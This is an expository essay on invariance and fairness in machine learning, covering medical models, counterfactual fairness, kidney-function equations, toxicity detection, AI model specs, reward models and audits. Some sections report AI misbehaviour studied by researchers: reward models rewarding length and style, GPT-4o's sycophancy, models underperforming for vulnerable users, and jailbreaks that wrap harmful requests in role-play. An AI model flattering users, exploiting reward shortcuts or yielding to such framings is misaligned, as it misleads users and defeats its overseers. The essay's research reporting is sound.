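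Veitch and colleagues tested both conditions on Amazon reviews with BERT, a language model from 2018. In one task, the model predicted from a review whether the product was listed as clothing, and they then swapped positive and negative adjectives. Penalizing violations of equalized odds, the right condition for this task, made the predictions more stable, while penalizing violations of demographic parity made them less stable. In another task, an ordinary model that predicted helpfulness did worse than chance once the link between sentiment and votes reversed, and penalizing violations of the condition suited to that task reduced the decline. These results support the theory, although Fawkes warns that a model can satisfy either condition without being close to invariant.

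Even perfect invariance can rule out useful information. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which really is more helpful. Because enthusiasm affects length, a rule that is invariant to sentiment cannot use length here, even if length predicts helpfulness on every website. Someone has to decide whether sentiment may influence the prediction through length.

### Variables that cause the disease

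In medicine, ignoring a variable can make a model less stable. Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024) point out in *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* that many diagnostic models use only a heart trace or an X-ray, even when the hospital has also recorded the patient's age and weight. These variables can both cause the disease and change the image or trace.

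In an invented example, 40% of older patients and 10% of younger ones have a heart disease. A sign on the heart trace appears in 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without it. Half of the patients at the training hospital are older, compared with 90% at a new hospital.

| Patients with the sign | Chance of disease, training hospital | Chance of disease, new hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
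| All | 57% | 70% |
| Older | 73% | 73% |
| Younger | 31% | 31% |

A model that isn't given the patient's age learns the 57%, which is too low at the new hospital. A model that uses age gives the right answer at both hospitals. Training the first model to remove all information about age from the heart signal would not help, because the disease is more common at the new hospital.

Blaas and colleagues prove that including a variable causally related to the disease keeps a model's predictions stable when only that variable's distribution changes. In one simulation, a model without the variable did worse than random guessing after a large shift. The gains were much smaller on 21,837 real heart recordings, where adding age helped slightly for some diagnoses and did no harm. If the relationship is only spurious, however, including the variable can make the model less robust. A developer therefore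 needs to know why age and disease are related before deciding whether to use age.

### Permitted and forbidden paths

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, apply the idea of invariance to people. A prediction Ŷ is *counterfactually fair* if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group:

$$P\big(\hat Y(a')=y \mid x, a\big) = P\big(\hat Y(a)=y \mid x, a\big)$$

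Here a is the person's actual value of a protected attribute such as race, a′ is any other value, and x is what the bank or employer knows about them. Ŷ(a′) is the prediction the same person would have received if their value had been a′. To check the condition, a developer infers the person's unrecorded background from the known facts, changes the protected attribute, and recalculates everything the attribute influences.

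One of the paper's examples is a bank that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. In the paper's causal graph, race, qualifications and employers' prejudice all influence employment, and employment influences default. To add invented figures, suppose the bank has equal numbers of Black and white applicants, and half of each group is qualified. Employers hire only qualified people, and 40% of employers refuse to hire Black people. Of the applicants with a job, 10% would default, compared with 40% of those without one.

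| The bank lends to | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Borrowers who default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employed people | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Qualified people | 50% | 50% | 16% |

Lending to employed people is not counterfactually fair, even though the bank never looks at race. One in five Black applicants is qualified but has no job because of a prejudiced employer, and would have received the loan if they had been white. The bank could instead lend to qualified people, which is counterfactually fair because race does not influence qualifications in this graph. But more borrowers default under this rule, so the bank loses money because of the employers' prejudice. Kusner and colleagues concede that this may seem unfair to banks, though they argue that fairer lending could weaken discrimination in the long run.

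*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) lets people decide which influences of a protected attribute to accept as non-discriminatory. A variable that the attribute influences in an accepted way is called a *resolving variable*. A rule shows *unresolved discrimination* if some chain of arrows in the causal graph leads from the attribute to the rule without passing through a resolving variable. A bank's rule of lending to employed people is therefore acceptable if the bank marks employment as resolving and discriminatory if it doesn't, even though the graph and the data are the same in both cases.

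One example is a dispute over admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted a smaller share of women than of men, but women had applied to more competitive departments, and within departments their acceptance rate was slightly higher. Someone who regards the choice of department as free will mark it as "resolving", meaning that they accept gender's influence on it as nondiscriminatory, but someone who thinks schools steered girls away from certain subjects may not.

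Under what Kilbertus and colleagues call the *skeptic viewpoint*, every path from the attribute is suspect unless a resolving variable justifies it. Under their *benevolent viewpoint*, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a *proxy*, such as a person's name, that someone has decided should not matter. Kilbertus's thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), describes marking variables this way as making "deliberate judgment calls".

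Data cannot replace these judgments. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that even after someone has marked the resolving variables, no test based only on the data can always determine whether a predictor shows unresolved discrimination. Their proof uses two causal graphs that produce identical data. The protected attribute affects the best predictor only through the resolving variable in one graph, but also through another path in the other.

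Deleting the protected attribute can make a fair rule unfair. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that knows which drivers have red cars. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In a linear version, with A for race, U for aggressiveness, X for the preference for red cars and Y for accidents,

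$$X = \alpha A + \beta U, \qquad Y = \gamma U$$

An insurer that sets prices by X alone charges members of that group more for their taste in cars. If it also uses race, ordinary regression gives

$$\hat Y = \frac{\gamma}{\beta}\,(X - \alpha A) = \gamma U$$

The influence of race cancels, leaving only the driver's aggressiveness. The model has to know the driver's race in order to ignore it.

Counterfactual fairness can also reduce accuracy. Kusner and colleagues used a survey of 21,790 American law students to predict first-year grades. The error was 0.873 for a model that used race, sex, test scores and earlier grades, and 0.894 for one that left out race and sex. For two counterfactually fair models, it was 0.918 and 0.929. The researchers considered the first-year grades biased, so part of the loss in accuracy may come from no longer reproducing that bias.

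Anthis and Veitch (2023) prove in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* that if a bias comes only from who ended up in the data, the best counterfactually fair rule is, under certain conditions, also the most accurate rule in a population without that bias. People who want such a rule are choosing a set of shifts that includes one to a fairer world than the one the data came from.

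Researchers disagree about whether causal reasoning is necessary. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are practically equivalent, and report that two simple methods beat three causal ones on several datasets. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, rejects the equivalence. Anthis and Veitch's results suggest that it holds only for some causal graphs, such as one in which race affects which crimes the police record but not who commits them. If the bias comes from selection, counterfactual fairness corresponds to other statistical conditions, such as equalized odds.

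A harder problem is what it means for the same person to have another race. Anthis and Veitch imagine a Black defendant called Bob and ask whether a white Bob would have had white parents, grown up in the same neighborhood or gone to the same school. The answers affect which facts about him a fair rule may use, and Anthis and Veitch don't claim to know which answers are right.

### Where causal, legal and moral standards conflict

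A feature can be legitimate in at least three senses. It is causally legitimate if its relation to the label comes from mechanisms that stay the same across the shift set. It is legally legitimate if the law allows its use, and morally legitimate if its use is justifiable to the people it affects.

In the lending example, employment is causally legitimate because having a job makes people less likely to default. Lenders may also legally consider it. But if a prejudiced employer refused to hire a qualified person, that person has a strong moral objection to the bank counting their unemployment against them, because doing so repeats the employer's injustice.

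The red-car example produces the opposite conflict. Using race there makes the prices fairer, but US law prohibits lenders, for instance, from considering race in credit decisions, so a bank that found the same pattern in its own data could not correct it this way.

Legal standards also differ. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a case about the death penalty in Georgia, the US Supreme Court held that a racial disparity was not enough to prove unconstitutional discrimination. The defendant had to show that race played a part in the decision. By that standard, the gap between 50% and 30% in the lending table would not by itself prove discrimination. Employment law can be stricter. Since *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), an employer whose requirement excludes far more Black than white applicants may have to show that the requirement is job-related.

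Some legal reasoning closely resembles counterfactual invariance. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court asked whether an employer would have made the same decision if the employee's sex had been different. An employer who fires a man for being attracted to men but would keep a woman attracted to men fails that test.

### Race in estimates of kidney function

Doctors judge kidney function by how much blood the kidneys filter per minute. Measuring this directly is slow, so they usually estimate it from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. A widely used 2009 equation, CKD-EPI, raised the estimate by 15.9% for Black patients. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, Black people in the underlying data had 15.9% more creatinine than white people with comparable kidney function, and the researchers suggested that greater muscle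 mass might explain this.

The adjustment affected who could receive a transplant. American patients can generally start accumulating time on the kidney waiting list once their kidney function falls to 20 milliliters per minute, scaled to body size. For a Black patient with an unadjusted estimate of 18, the adjustment would have raised the estimate to about 21, so the patient would have had to wait. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) reports that the calculation delayed Black patients' access to transplants for years.

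Critics of the adjustment also argue that race is an unstable feature. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* explains that the international kidney guidelines reject the use of race because its meaning changes between places and over time. *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* notes that the Black participants in the CKD-EPI data were African Americans, while those in a European project came from France, Ivory Coast and Congo. An adjustment estimated from one of these groups may not suit the others.

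The evidence on accuracy is mixed. In *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, Zelnick and colleagues studied Black patients whose measured kidney function was between 15 and 45. The adjusted estimates were 3.1 too high on average, and the unadjusted ones 1.7 too low. But *Analysis of Estimated and Measured Glomerular Filtration Rates and the CKD-EPI Equation*, which uses the same cohort, argues that choosing patients for their low measurements makes almost any estimate look too high, and other patients chosen this way showed the same pattern. When the researchers chose patients by their estimates instead, they found no bias in the adjusted equation among Black patients, and concluded that dropping the adjustment would introduce bias.

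This is a strong objection to Zelnick and colleagues' comparison, but other data also point to overestimation. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a review of several studies, found that creatinine equations with a race adjustment tended to overestimate filtration rates in Black people. The largest underestimate it found, 12.3 on average in one study, occurred when researchers deleted the adjustment from an equation they had fitted with it.

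The researchers behind CKD-EPI therefore fitted a new equation without race in 2021. Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed it, reported these typical errors in the *New England Journal of Medicine*:

| Equation | Black patients | Other patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, race adjustment deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

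For Black patients, the new equation is about as inaccurate as the original but errs in the opposite direction. Overestimating kidney function can delay a transplant or a visit to a specialist, while underestimating it can lead doctors to diagnose kidney disease too readily or give too little of a drug. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* calculated that deleting the adjustment would classify about 981,000 more Black adults as having chronic kidney disease. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation for 340 Black cancer patients in which deleting the adjustment increased the number who would receive a changed dose or no treatment by 61% to 163%, depending on the drug.

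A better measurement can make the choice between these errors less important. Inker and colleagues found that race-free equations using both creatinine and cystatin C, another substance in the blood, were more accurate than those using only one, and their errors differed less between the two groups. A developer who finds that race predicts an outcome has good reason to look for the factor it stands in for.

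American medicine has largely moved toward the equations that leave out race, though *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that health systems have adopted them unevenly. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organizations called for using them in medication decisions too. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes similar changes in a growing number of medical specialties.

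### Medical images that reveal race

Someone can delete a race term from an equation, but an X-ray has no such term to delete. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Judy Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, and the networks reached AUC scores between 0.91 and 0.99. Differences in body size and disease frequency explained little of this ability.

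The case for removing information about race is that a network could use race as a shortcut and miss disease more often in some groups. The arguments against removing it are that a network can encode race without relying on it, and that methods for equalizing performance can harm everyone. Haoran Zhang and colleagues found in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) that methods that achieved equality between groups did so by lowering performance for all of them.

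In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yuzhe Yang and colleagues tested whether medical imaging models stay fair at new hospitals. They used six chest X-ray datasets from around the world, as well as images of skin and eyes. Correcting for demographic shortcuts reduced the gaps between groups on data like the training data, but the models that were fairest on that data were often not the fairest in new settings. Models that encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer in those settings.

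A hospital choosing among equally accurate models therefore has some reason to prefer the one that encodes race least. The evidence is weaker that removing race from a particular model will help, because the models compared may also have differed in other ways. It also does not justify removing every demographic variable, since age, for example, can be a cause of the disease.

### Identity words in toxicity detection

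Websites use toxicity detectors to find abusive comments. Adragna, Creager and colleagues report in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* that, in a dataset of comments on news articles, annotators labeled about 28% of comments about Black people as toxic, compared with 11% of all comments. Part of the gap may come from biased annotators, but Bell and Wang regard the underlying pattern as real and stable, because minority groups receive a great deal of abuse online.

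A detector that uses this pattern can be accurate and still treat people unfairly. Suppose a website deletes any comment with a more than 50% chance of being toxic, and a comment's wording, apart from any identity words, suggests a 30% chance. Based on the dataset's figures, mentioning Black people roughly triples the odds, which raises the chance to about 57% if the mention and the rest of the wording are independent clues. The website would delete all such comments that mention Black people, although about 43% of them are harmless, and keep equally worded comments about other subjects. Many of the harmless ones may come from Black people writing about their own lives. Bell and Wang cite research in which detectors gave high toxicity scores to neutral uses of "gay" and "lesbian".

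Identity words are arguably legitimate features because a detector needs them to recognize some kinds of abuse. "I hate mosquitoes" is harmless and "I hate Muslims" is not, but a detector that ignored whether a comment mentioned a group would have to treat the two alike. A more reasonable requirement is that replacing one group with another, such as Muslims with Christians, should not change the result. Groups that receive a lot of abuse could also submit harmless comments about themselves to stress-test the detector.

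Adragna and colleagues tried to solve the problem with invariant risk minimization. In their two training environments, comments that mentioned a given group were toxic 80% and 90% of the time, and in the test environment 10% of the time. A model trained to minimize average loss correctly classified 48.2% of the test comments about Black people, while a model trained with invariant risk minimization correctly classified 58.1%. The average gap in error rates between comments that did and did not mention Black people fell from about 50 percentage points to 30. Accuracy did not improve for comments about neurodiversity. The researchers also chose the settings partly by looking at test results.

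They then investigated which feature the invariant method had found. When they represented each comment by the average of its words, which hides its length, the method did no better than chance. They concluded that it had probably relied on comment length. Length was a fairly stable clue in this dataset, but it does not make a comment toxic, and few people would accept it as a reason for deleting their comments.

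## What language models are required to ignore

A toxicity detector has one task, so people can debate which words should affect its output. A general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude may have to grade an essay, recommend a film and explain a diagnosis in the same conversation. The user's age is irrelevant to the grade but may matter for the film and the diagnosis. No fixed list of spurious features could cover every task, so the companies that build assistants describe in prose what should and should not change an answer.

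### Invariances written in prose

Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an assistant should be fair by "considering relevant context and ignoring irrelevant details". In OpenAI's example, a user asks the assistant to score Mike's proof of the Pythagorean theorem, then submits the same proof under the name Maria. The assistant must give both submissions the same score.

This is counterfactual invariance applied to a single number. For longer answers, OpenAI requires less to stay the same. Under its rule against *sycophancy*, which means flattering users or agreeing with them to please them, the factual parts of an answer to an objective question must not depend on how the user phrases the question. The assistant may still acknowledge the user's opinion, so two answers can differ in wording and both obey the rule.

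The October 2025 version of the Spec also ranks its rules by who can override them:

| What varies | What should stay the same | Who can change this |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The name on a proof | The score | Only OpenAI |
| The user's opinion on a factual question | The facts in the answer | A developer or user, by explicit instruction |
| The user's opinion on a contested moral or political question | A balanced account of the main views | A developer or user |
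| A command hidden in text that the user pastes in | The assistant's actions | Someone with authority who tells the assistant to obey the text |

A school that builds a grading tool on OpenAI's models therefore cannot tell it to mark Maria down. But a developer can instruct an assistant to always argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI concedes that the assistant's users may not know about the instruction.

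Other passages require the assistant to adapt. If a user asks for the roster of "the Giants" and the assistant's memory shows that the user is a fan of the San Francisco baseball team, it should give that team's roster. Without such a memory, it should ask which team the user means.

OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how the model should use past conversations and memories to understand what people want. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the model should adjust to a user's history without overgeneralizing from it, overriding the details of a request or revealing private information. Mowshowitz, a writer, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, but he complains that many of the new examples have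 obvious answers and give little guidance for difficult cases.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, relies more on explaining values and less on rules, but it contains similar requirements. Claude should not flatter users, and by default it should give balanced information on contested political questions. Companies that build products on Claude can adjust the political default, but they cannot make Claude illegally discriminate against users because of a protected characteristic. Claude should adapt if there are signs that a user is a child, but it should not guess the user's age from weak evidence.

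Both companies also want their models to behave the same way in a test as in real use. Anthropic asks this of Claude in general terms. The new Spec requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise.

### Who wrote the rules

OpenAI writes the Spec and decides how much of it developers and users can change. It has asked the public for opinions. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* mentions a pilot study with more than 1,000 users, and in August 2025 OpenAI reported on a survey in which over 1,000 people in various countries compared possible answers from its models. OpenAI then chose which of the resulting changes to adopt.

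Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, is the main author of Claude's constitution. Anthropic also sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*.

In an earlier experiment that gave the public a larger role, *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on those principles. About half of them overlapped with the principles Anthropic was using at the time. This model showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's principles, and was about as good at language and mathematics. This is good evidence that public drafting is practical, but the participants were all American, while the assistants have users all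 over the world.

### A question about breast screening

Suppose several people ask an assistant whether they need a mammogram, an X-ray that screens for breast cancer. They have no symptoms and no unusual risk. In the United States, the Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel, recommended a schedule in 2024 that differs from the one used by Britain's National Health Service (NHS):

| Woman's age | United States | Britain |
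| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | No routine screening | No routine screening |
| 42 | Every two years | No routine screening |
| 62 | Every two years | Every three years |
| 72 | Every two years | Only if she asks |

Age and sex should change the answer, although the word "man" is only a rough guide, because a transgender man who has not had chest surgery may still need screening. The explanation of what mammograms can and cannot detect should stay the same for everyone, as should the advice to have a new lump examined promptly, whether the person lives in Leeds or Chicago.

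The hard case is the British woman of 42. One view is that the assistant should give her the NHS screening schedule, because that is the care she can get for free, and an American recommendation might only worry her. The other view is that the assistant should tell her that experts elsewhere advise screening at her age, because her body is no different from an American woman's.

The medical evidence does not settle when screening should start. A large British trial found that yearly mammograms for women in their forties prevented about one death from breast cancer for every 1,000 women screened. Whether that benefit justifies the false alarms, cost and unnecessary treatment is a value judgment of the kind Rudner described. An assistant that gives only the local schedule presents a national authority's judgment as medical fact. The better answer gives the NHS schedule first, then the earlier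 start that American experts recommend, and explains the trade-off. OpenAI's fairness rule doesn't require this answer, because it tells the assistant to use relevant context but doesn't specify how much weight a country's policy deserves.

Using a patient's sex can be just as contentious when it changes only a probability. Suppose that among 45-year-olds with a certain kind of chest pain, 3% of men and 1.5% of women are having a heart attack (the figures are invented). An assistant that recommends an emergency visit whenever the risk is at least 2% will send the men to hospital and tell the women to wait. People who care mainly about accurate forecasts may accept this, but others may object that a missed heart attack is as bad for a woman as for a man, and that the 1.5% figure underestimates the risk if doctors have often missed heart attacks in women.

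With a threshold of 1%, both groups get the same advice, so the dispute over sex no longer affects anyone's treatment. But for every 1,000 women who follow the advice, 985 go to hospital without having a heart attack. People who want the answer to be invariant to sex also have to decide how many unnecessary visits are acceptable.

### Reward models that prefer length and style

Companies cannot rely on a written rule alone, so they also train their models to follow it. One common method uses a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers during training. People compare pairs of answers to the same question, and the reward model learns scores that predict their choices. If x is the question, y₁ and y₂ are the answers and r is the score, the usual formula is

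$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula does not account for why people preferred an answer. If they tended to choose longer answers because those were more complete, the reward model can learn to reward length itself.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained language models with a reward based only on the length of the answer. This reproduced most of the improvement that an ordinary reward model had produced.

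Style causes a similar problem. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a reward model prefers a correct answer to a subtly wrong one when the wrong answer is longer or has more elaborate formatting. The best reward models chose correctly only 46.6% of the time in such cases, which is worse than chance. Reward models for questions about images can also rely on the text alone. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that models that did this generalized poorly to new data, and proposes giving more weight to training examples that a text-only model gets wrong.

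A reward model can also learn to please users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it made the model flatter users excessively. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy.

To remove these shortcuts, *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) adds training pairs in which one or both answers were written for a different question. An answer to the right question is always labelled better than an answer to another question, whatever its length or format, and two answers to other questions are labelled a tie. This raised a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, from 80.6% to 84.2%. The length-corrected win rate against a reference assistant also rose, from 33.5% for an assistant trained with the old reward model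 to 52.5% for one trained with the new model.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) use more precise pairs in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. Their method, Crome, works as follows:

1. Ask a language model which qualities should determine the score for a given question, such as accuracy.
2. Rewrite an answer so that one of these qualities gets better or worse, and train the reward model to prefer the better version.
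3. Add pairs that differ mainly in other respects, such as style, and train the reward model to score them equally.

Crome improved average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%. It treats anything outside the chosen qualities as irrelevant, so it doesn't need a list of spurious features. In *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, the developer names a spurious attribute, such as length, and training penalizes the reward model if its scores are distributed differently for short and long answers.

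The penalty leaves the choice with a person, but it can remove a good reason to prefer a longer answer, just as invariance to sentiment did with detailed product reviews. Crome avoids this if its list of qualities includes completeness. But a language model writes that list, so unless someone reviews it, no person has decided what counts as a good answer.

### Training a model to give the same answer twice

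*Consistency training* applies the same idea to the assistant itself. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced one version in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*:

1. Ask the model a question and save its answer.
2. Add an irrelevant cue to the question, such as "I think the answer is A".
3. Train the model to give the saved answer to the altered question.

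The model provides its own training target, so nobody has to supply the correct answer. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to resist one kind of cue and tested it on new tasks. Biased reasoning fell by 86% for that cue and by an average of 37% for other kinds of cue absent from training. The 37% drop is encouraging because no developer can list every cue, but the gap between the two figures shows that the developer's choice of cues still matters a great deal.

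*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) also applies the method to jailbreaks, which are prompts that wrap a harmful request in a story or a role-play so that the model will answer it. Training Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on pairs of prompts with and without the wrapping cut the attacks' success rate on one test from 67.8% to 2.9%. The researchers also tried training the model's internal activity, instead of its answers, to match across each pair. This reduced sycophancy about equally well but was less effective against jailbreaks.

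The value of training a model to ignore a cue depends on which cue is chosen. A model should ignore "I think the answer is A" when stating a fact about chemistry, but training it to ignore "I am eight years old" would be dangerous, because the right dose of a painkiller depends on age.

The saved answer can also contain an assumption. If someone asks about mammograms without naming a country, a model may give the American schedule. Training it to give the same answer to a user who mentions living in Britain would make it consistent but wrong about what the NHS offers. For attributes such as sex or country, a developer therefore has to check the answer given to users who don't state the attribute before using it as the standard for everyone else.

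### How answers vary with the user

OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). Several studies have measured how much models' answers change with details about the user.

The results for names alone are fairly reassuring. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI gave ChatGPT the same requests, changing only the user's name. They found no difference in overall answer quality between names that suggest different genders or races. Fewer than 1% of the differences between answers reflected a harmful stereotype. However, a language model did most of the judging, and the figure excludes differences that matter to users but don't fit a stereotype.

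Fuller descriptions of users had larger effects. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) put short biographies of invented users before factual questions. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, refused to answer about 11% of questions from less educated users who were not native English speakers, compared with 3.6% without a biography. Newer models may do better, but a test that changes only the name would have missed this problem.

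Some of the strongest evidence comes from medicine. *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, varying only the description of the patient. The models recommended mental health assessments for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times as often as doctors considered appropriate. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as having a high income. A patient's income has no bearing on whether a scan is medically necessary, so there is no reasonable disagreement here, unlike in the dispute over mammograms.

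The way a patient writes can affect the medical advice a language model gives. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) added typing errors, extra spaces, or hesitant or dramatic language to patients' messages without changing the medical facts. These changes made four models about 7% to 9% more likely to tell patients to look after themselves at home. A patient who is frightened or writes poorly in English could therefore be less likely to see a doctor.

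Remembering earlier conversations gives assistants more information to adapt to, but also more chances to flatter the user. According to MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* (2026), a long history can lead a model to mirror the user's views. In the underlying study, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people. Giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a stored profile of the user increased its tendency to agree too readily by 45%.

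Sycophancy also varies with the subject of the conversation. Anthropic examined conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, the two worst subjects, according to figures quoted by the programmer Willison. Good advice on both subjects depends heavily on the person's beliefs and circumstances, so it is harder to say which parts of an answer should have stayed the same.

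## Can a declared invariance be checked?

A *declared invariance* is one that someone has written down as a requirement on a system, and the wording determines how far anyone can check it. A school that buys a grading tool can test whether Mike and Maria get the same score for the same proof, but it can't test a promise that the tool is "robust" if nobody has specified what should stay the same or under which changes.

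### What a declaration has to contain

Most of what a declaration needs to contain comes from the four parts of Freiesleben and Grote's definition of robustness, which range from what should stay stable to how much variation is tolerable. I-SPEC's list of mutable variables covers only what may change. A declaration also needs to state the exact version of the system, because an update can change any result, and to record who chose the terms and why.

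An invented declaration for the X-ray model might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| System | Version 2.1 of the pneumonia detector, including the software that prepares the images and the risk score above which it reports pneumonia |
| Behavior to preserve | The diagnosis when only the metal token moves, the share of pneumonia cases found, and the share of healthy patients cleared |
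| What may change, and how far | Any of five listed scanners, portable scans in 10% to 90% of images, and pneumonia in 1% to 40% of images |
| Exclusions | Children, because the training data include none, and future scanners, because nobody has images from them |
| Pass mark | Moving the token changes fewer than 1% of diagnoses. At every hospital, the detector finds at least 85% of pneumonia cases and clears at least 85% of healthy patients. The evidence for each must reach 95% confidence. |
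| Who chose, and why | The developer took the scanners from its sales records. Radiologists added portable scans because their sickest patients cannot stand. Doctors and patients set the pass marks after comparing the harm of missed pneumonia with that of unnecessary treatment. |
| Next check | After any retraining, or when a hospital leaves the listed ranges |

Without the range for portable scans, a hospital where the detector failed could argue with the developer about whether the failure broke the declaration.

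Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, studied what an audit of such a claim needs. They screened 2,890 records, kept 74 studies and drew 43 requirements from them. They asked 128 researchers and practitioners to rate each requirement, and 81% of the ratings expressed agreement. They added a 44th requirement after two respondents pointed out that the list did not adequately cover components from other companies. If a detector contains another company's pretrained network, for example, the auditor should state how lack of access to that network limits the conclusion.

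The auditor should also justify what the audit leaves out and disclose who selected and paid for it. The audit should measure any loss of accuracy or fairness that comes with a gain in robustness, and it should be repeated when the model or its conditions change.

The ratings show that people in the field find these requirements sensible, but only 143 of the 1,720 people invited to the survey replied. The researchers have not tested the requirements in real audits, so nobody knows yet whether an audit that met all 44 would catch a detector that relies on the token.

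Owotogbe and colleagues also distinguish three levels of access. With *black-box* access, an auditor can send inputs to a system and see its outputs. *White-box* access adds the model's weights and internal activity. *Outside-the-box* access covers code, documents, data and the developer's own test results. Four common kinds of check don't need the weights:

| Check | What it tests | What the auditor needs |
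| --- | --- | --- |
| Paired inputs | Whether the output stays the same when one attribute changes | Permission to run the model on altered inputs |
| Comparison of environments | Whether a relation or error rate is the same everywhere | Predictions and correct labels from each environment |
| Search for the worst shift | How high the error gets within a declared family of shifts | The model's error on each case, and records of the variables that may shift |
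| Certificate | Whether the error stays below a bound for every distribution in a set | Error statistics for each group |

### Changing one attribute at a time

For the metal token, a check with paired inputs works as follows:

1. Choose X-rays at random.
2. Make a copy of each one and digitally move the token to the other side.
3. Run the detector on both versions and count how often the diagnosis changes.

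If no diagnosis changes in 299 pairs, the auditor can be 95% confident that moving the token changes fewer than 1% of diagnoses. If one changes, the auditor needs 473 pairs to reach the same conclusion. The auditor should count individual changes, because if moving the token turned 5% of diagnoses from healthy to pneumonia and another 5% from pneumonia to healthy, the overall rate of pneumonia diagnoses would stay the same.

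This check would expose a rule that depends only on the token, even at hospitals where it is accurate. OpenAI's study of names in ChatGPT used the same approach.

The main weakness is that altered inputs may be unrealistic. Moving the token can leave a smudge, and the detector may react to the smudge instead of the token's position. The auditor can test for this by cutting out the token and pasting it back in the same place. If the diagnosis changes, the editing caused the change. Radiologists can also try to pick out the edited images, and technicians can X-ray a mannequin with the token on each side.

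Some attributes of an X-ray are much harder to change alone. The scanner affects every pixel, and age affects the bones, heart and lungs. An auditor who wants to see the same patient 30 years older needs a model of how aging changes an X-ray, and errors in that model can carry over to the edited image. When no realistic edit is possible, the best substitute is to compare real patients from different environments.

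That comparison is also useful after a detector passes the token test. Zech and colleagues trained a network that could distinguish Mount Sinai's departments without error, so a detector that ignores the token may still recognize the department from something else in the image.

### Comparing environments

An auditor can test whether a relation is constant by running the model on unused cases from each hospital, grouping patients by predicted risk, and comparing the share of each group that has pneumonia across hospitals. In the invented example of hospitals A and B, a token on the left meant a 59% chance of pneumonia at A and 86% at B. With 100 such patients at each hospital, a difference this large would almost never arise by chance.

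Detecting a small difference takes far more data. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing 70% from 73%, the auditor needs about 3,550 patients at each hospital. Finding no significant difference may therefore mean only that the test was too small.

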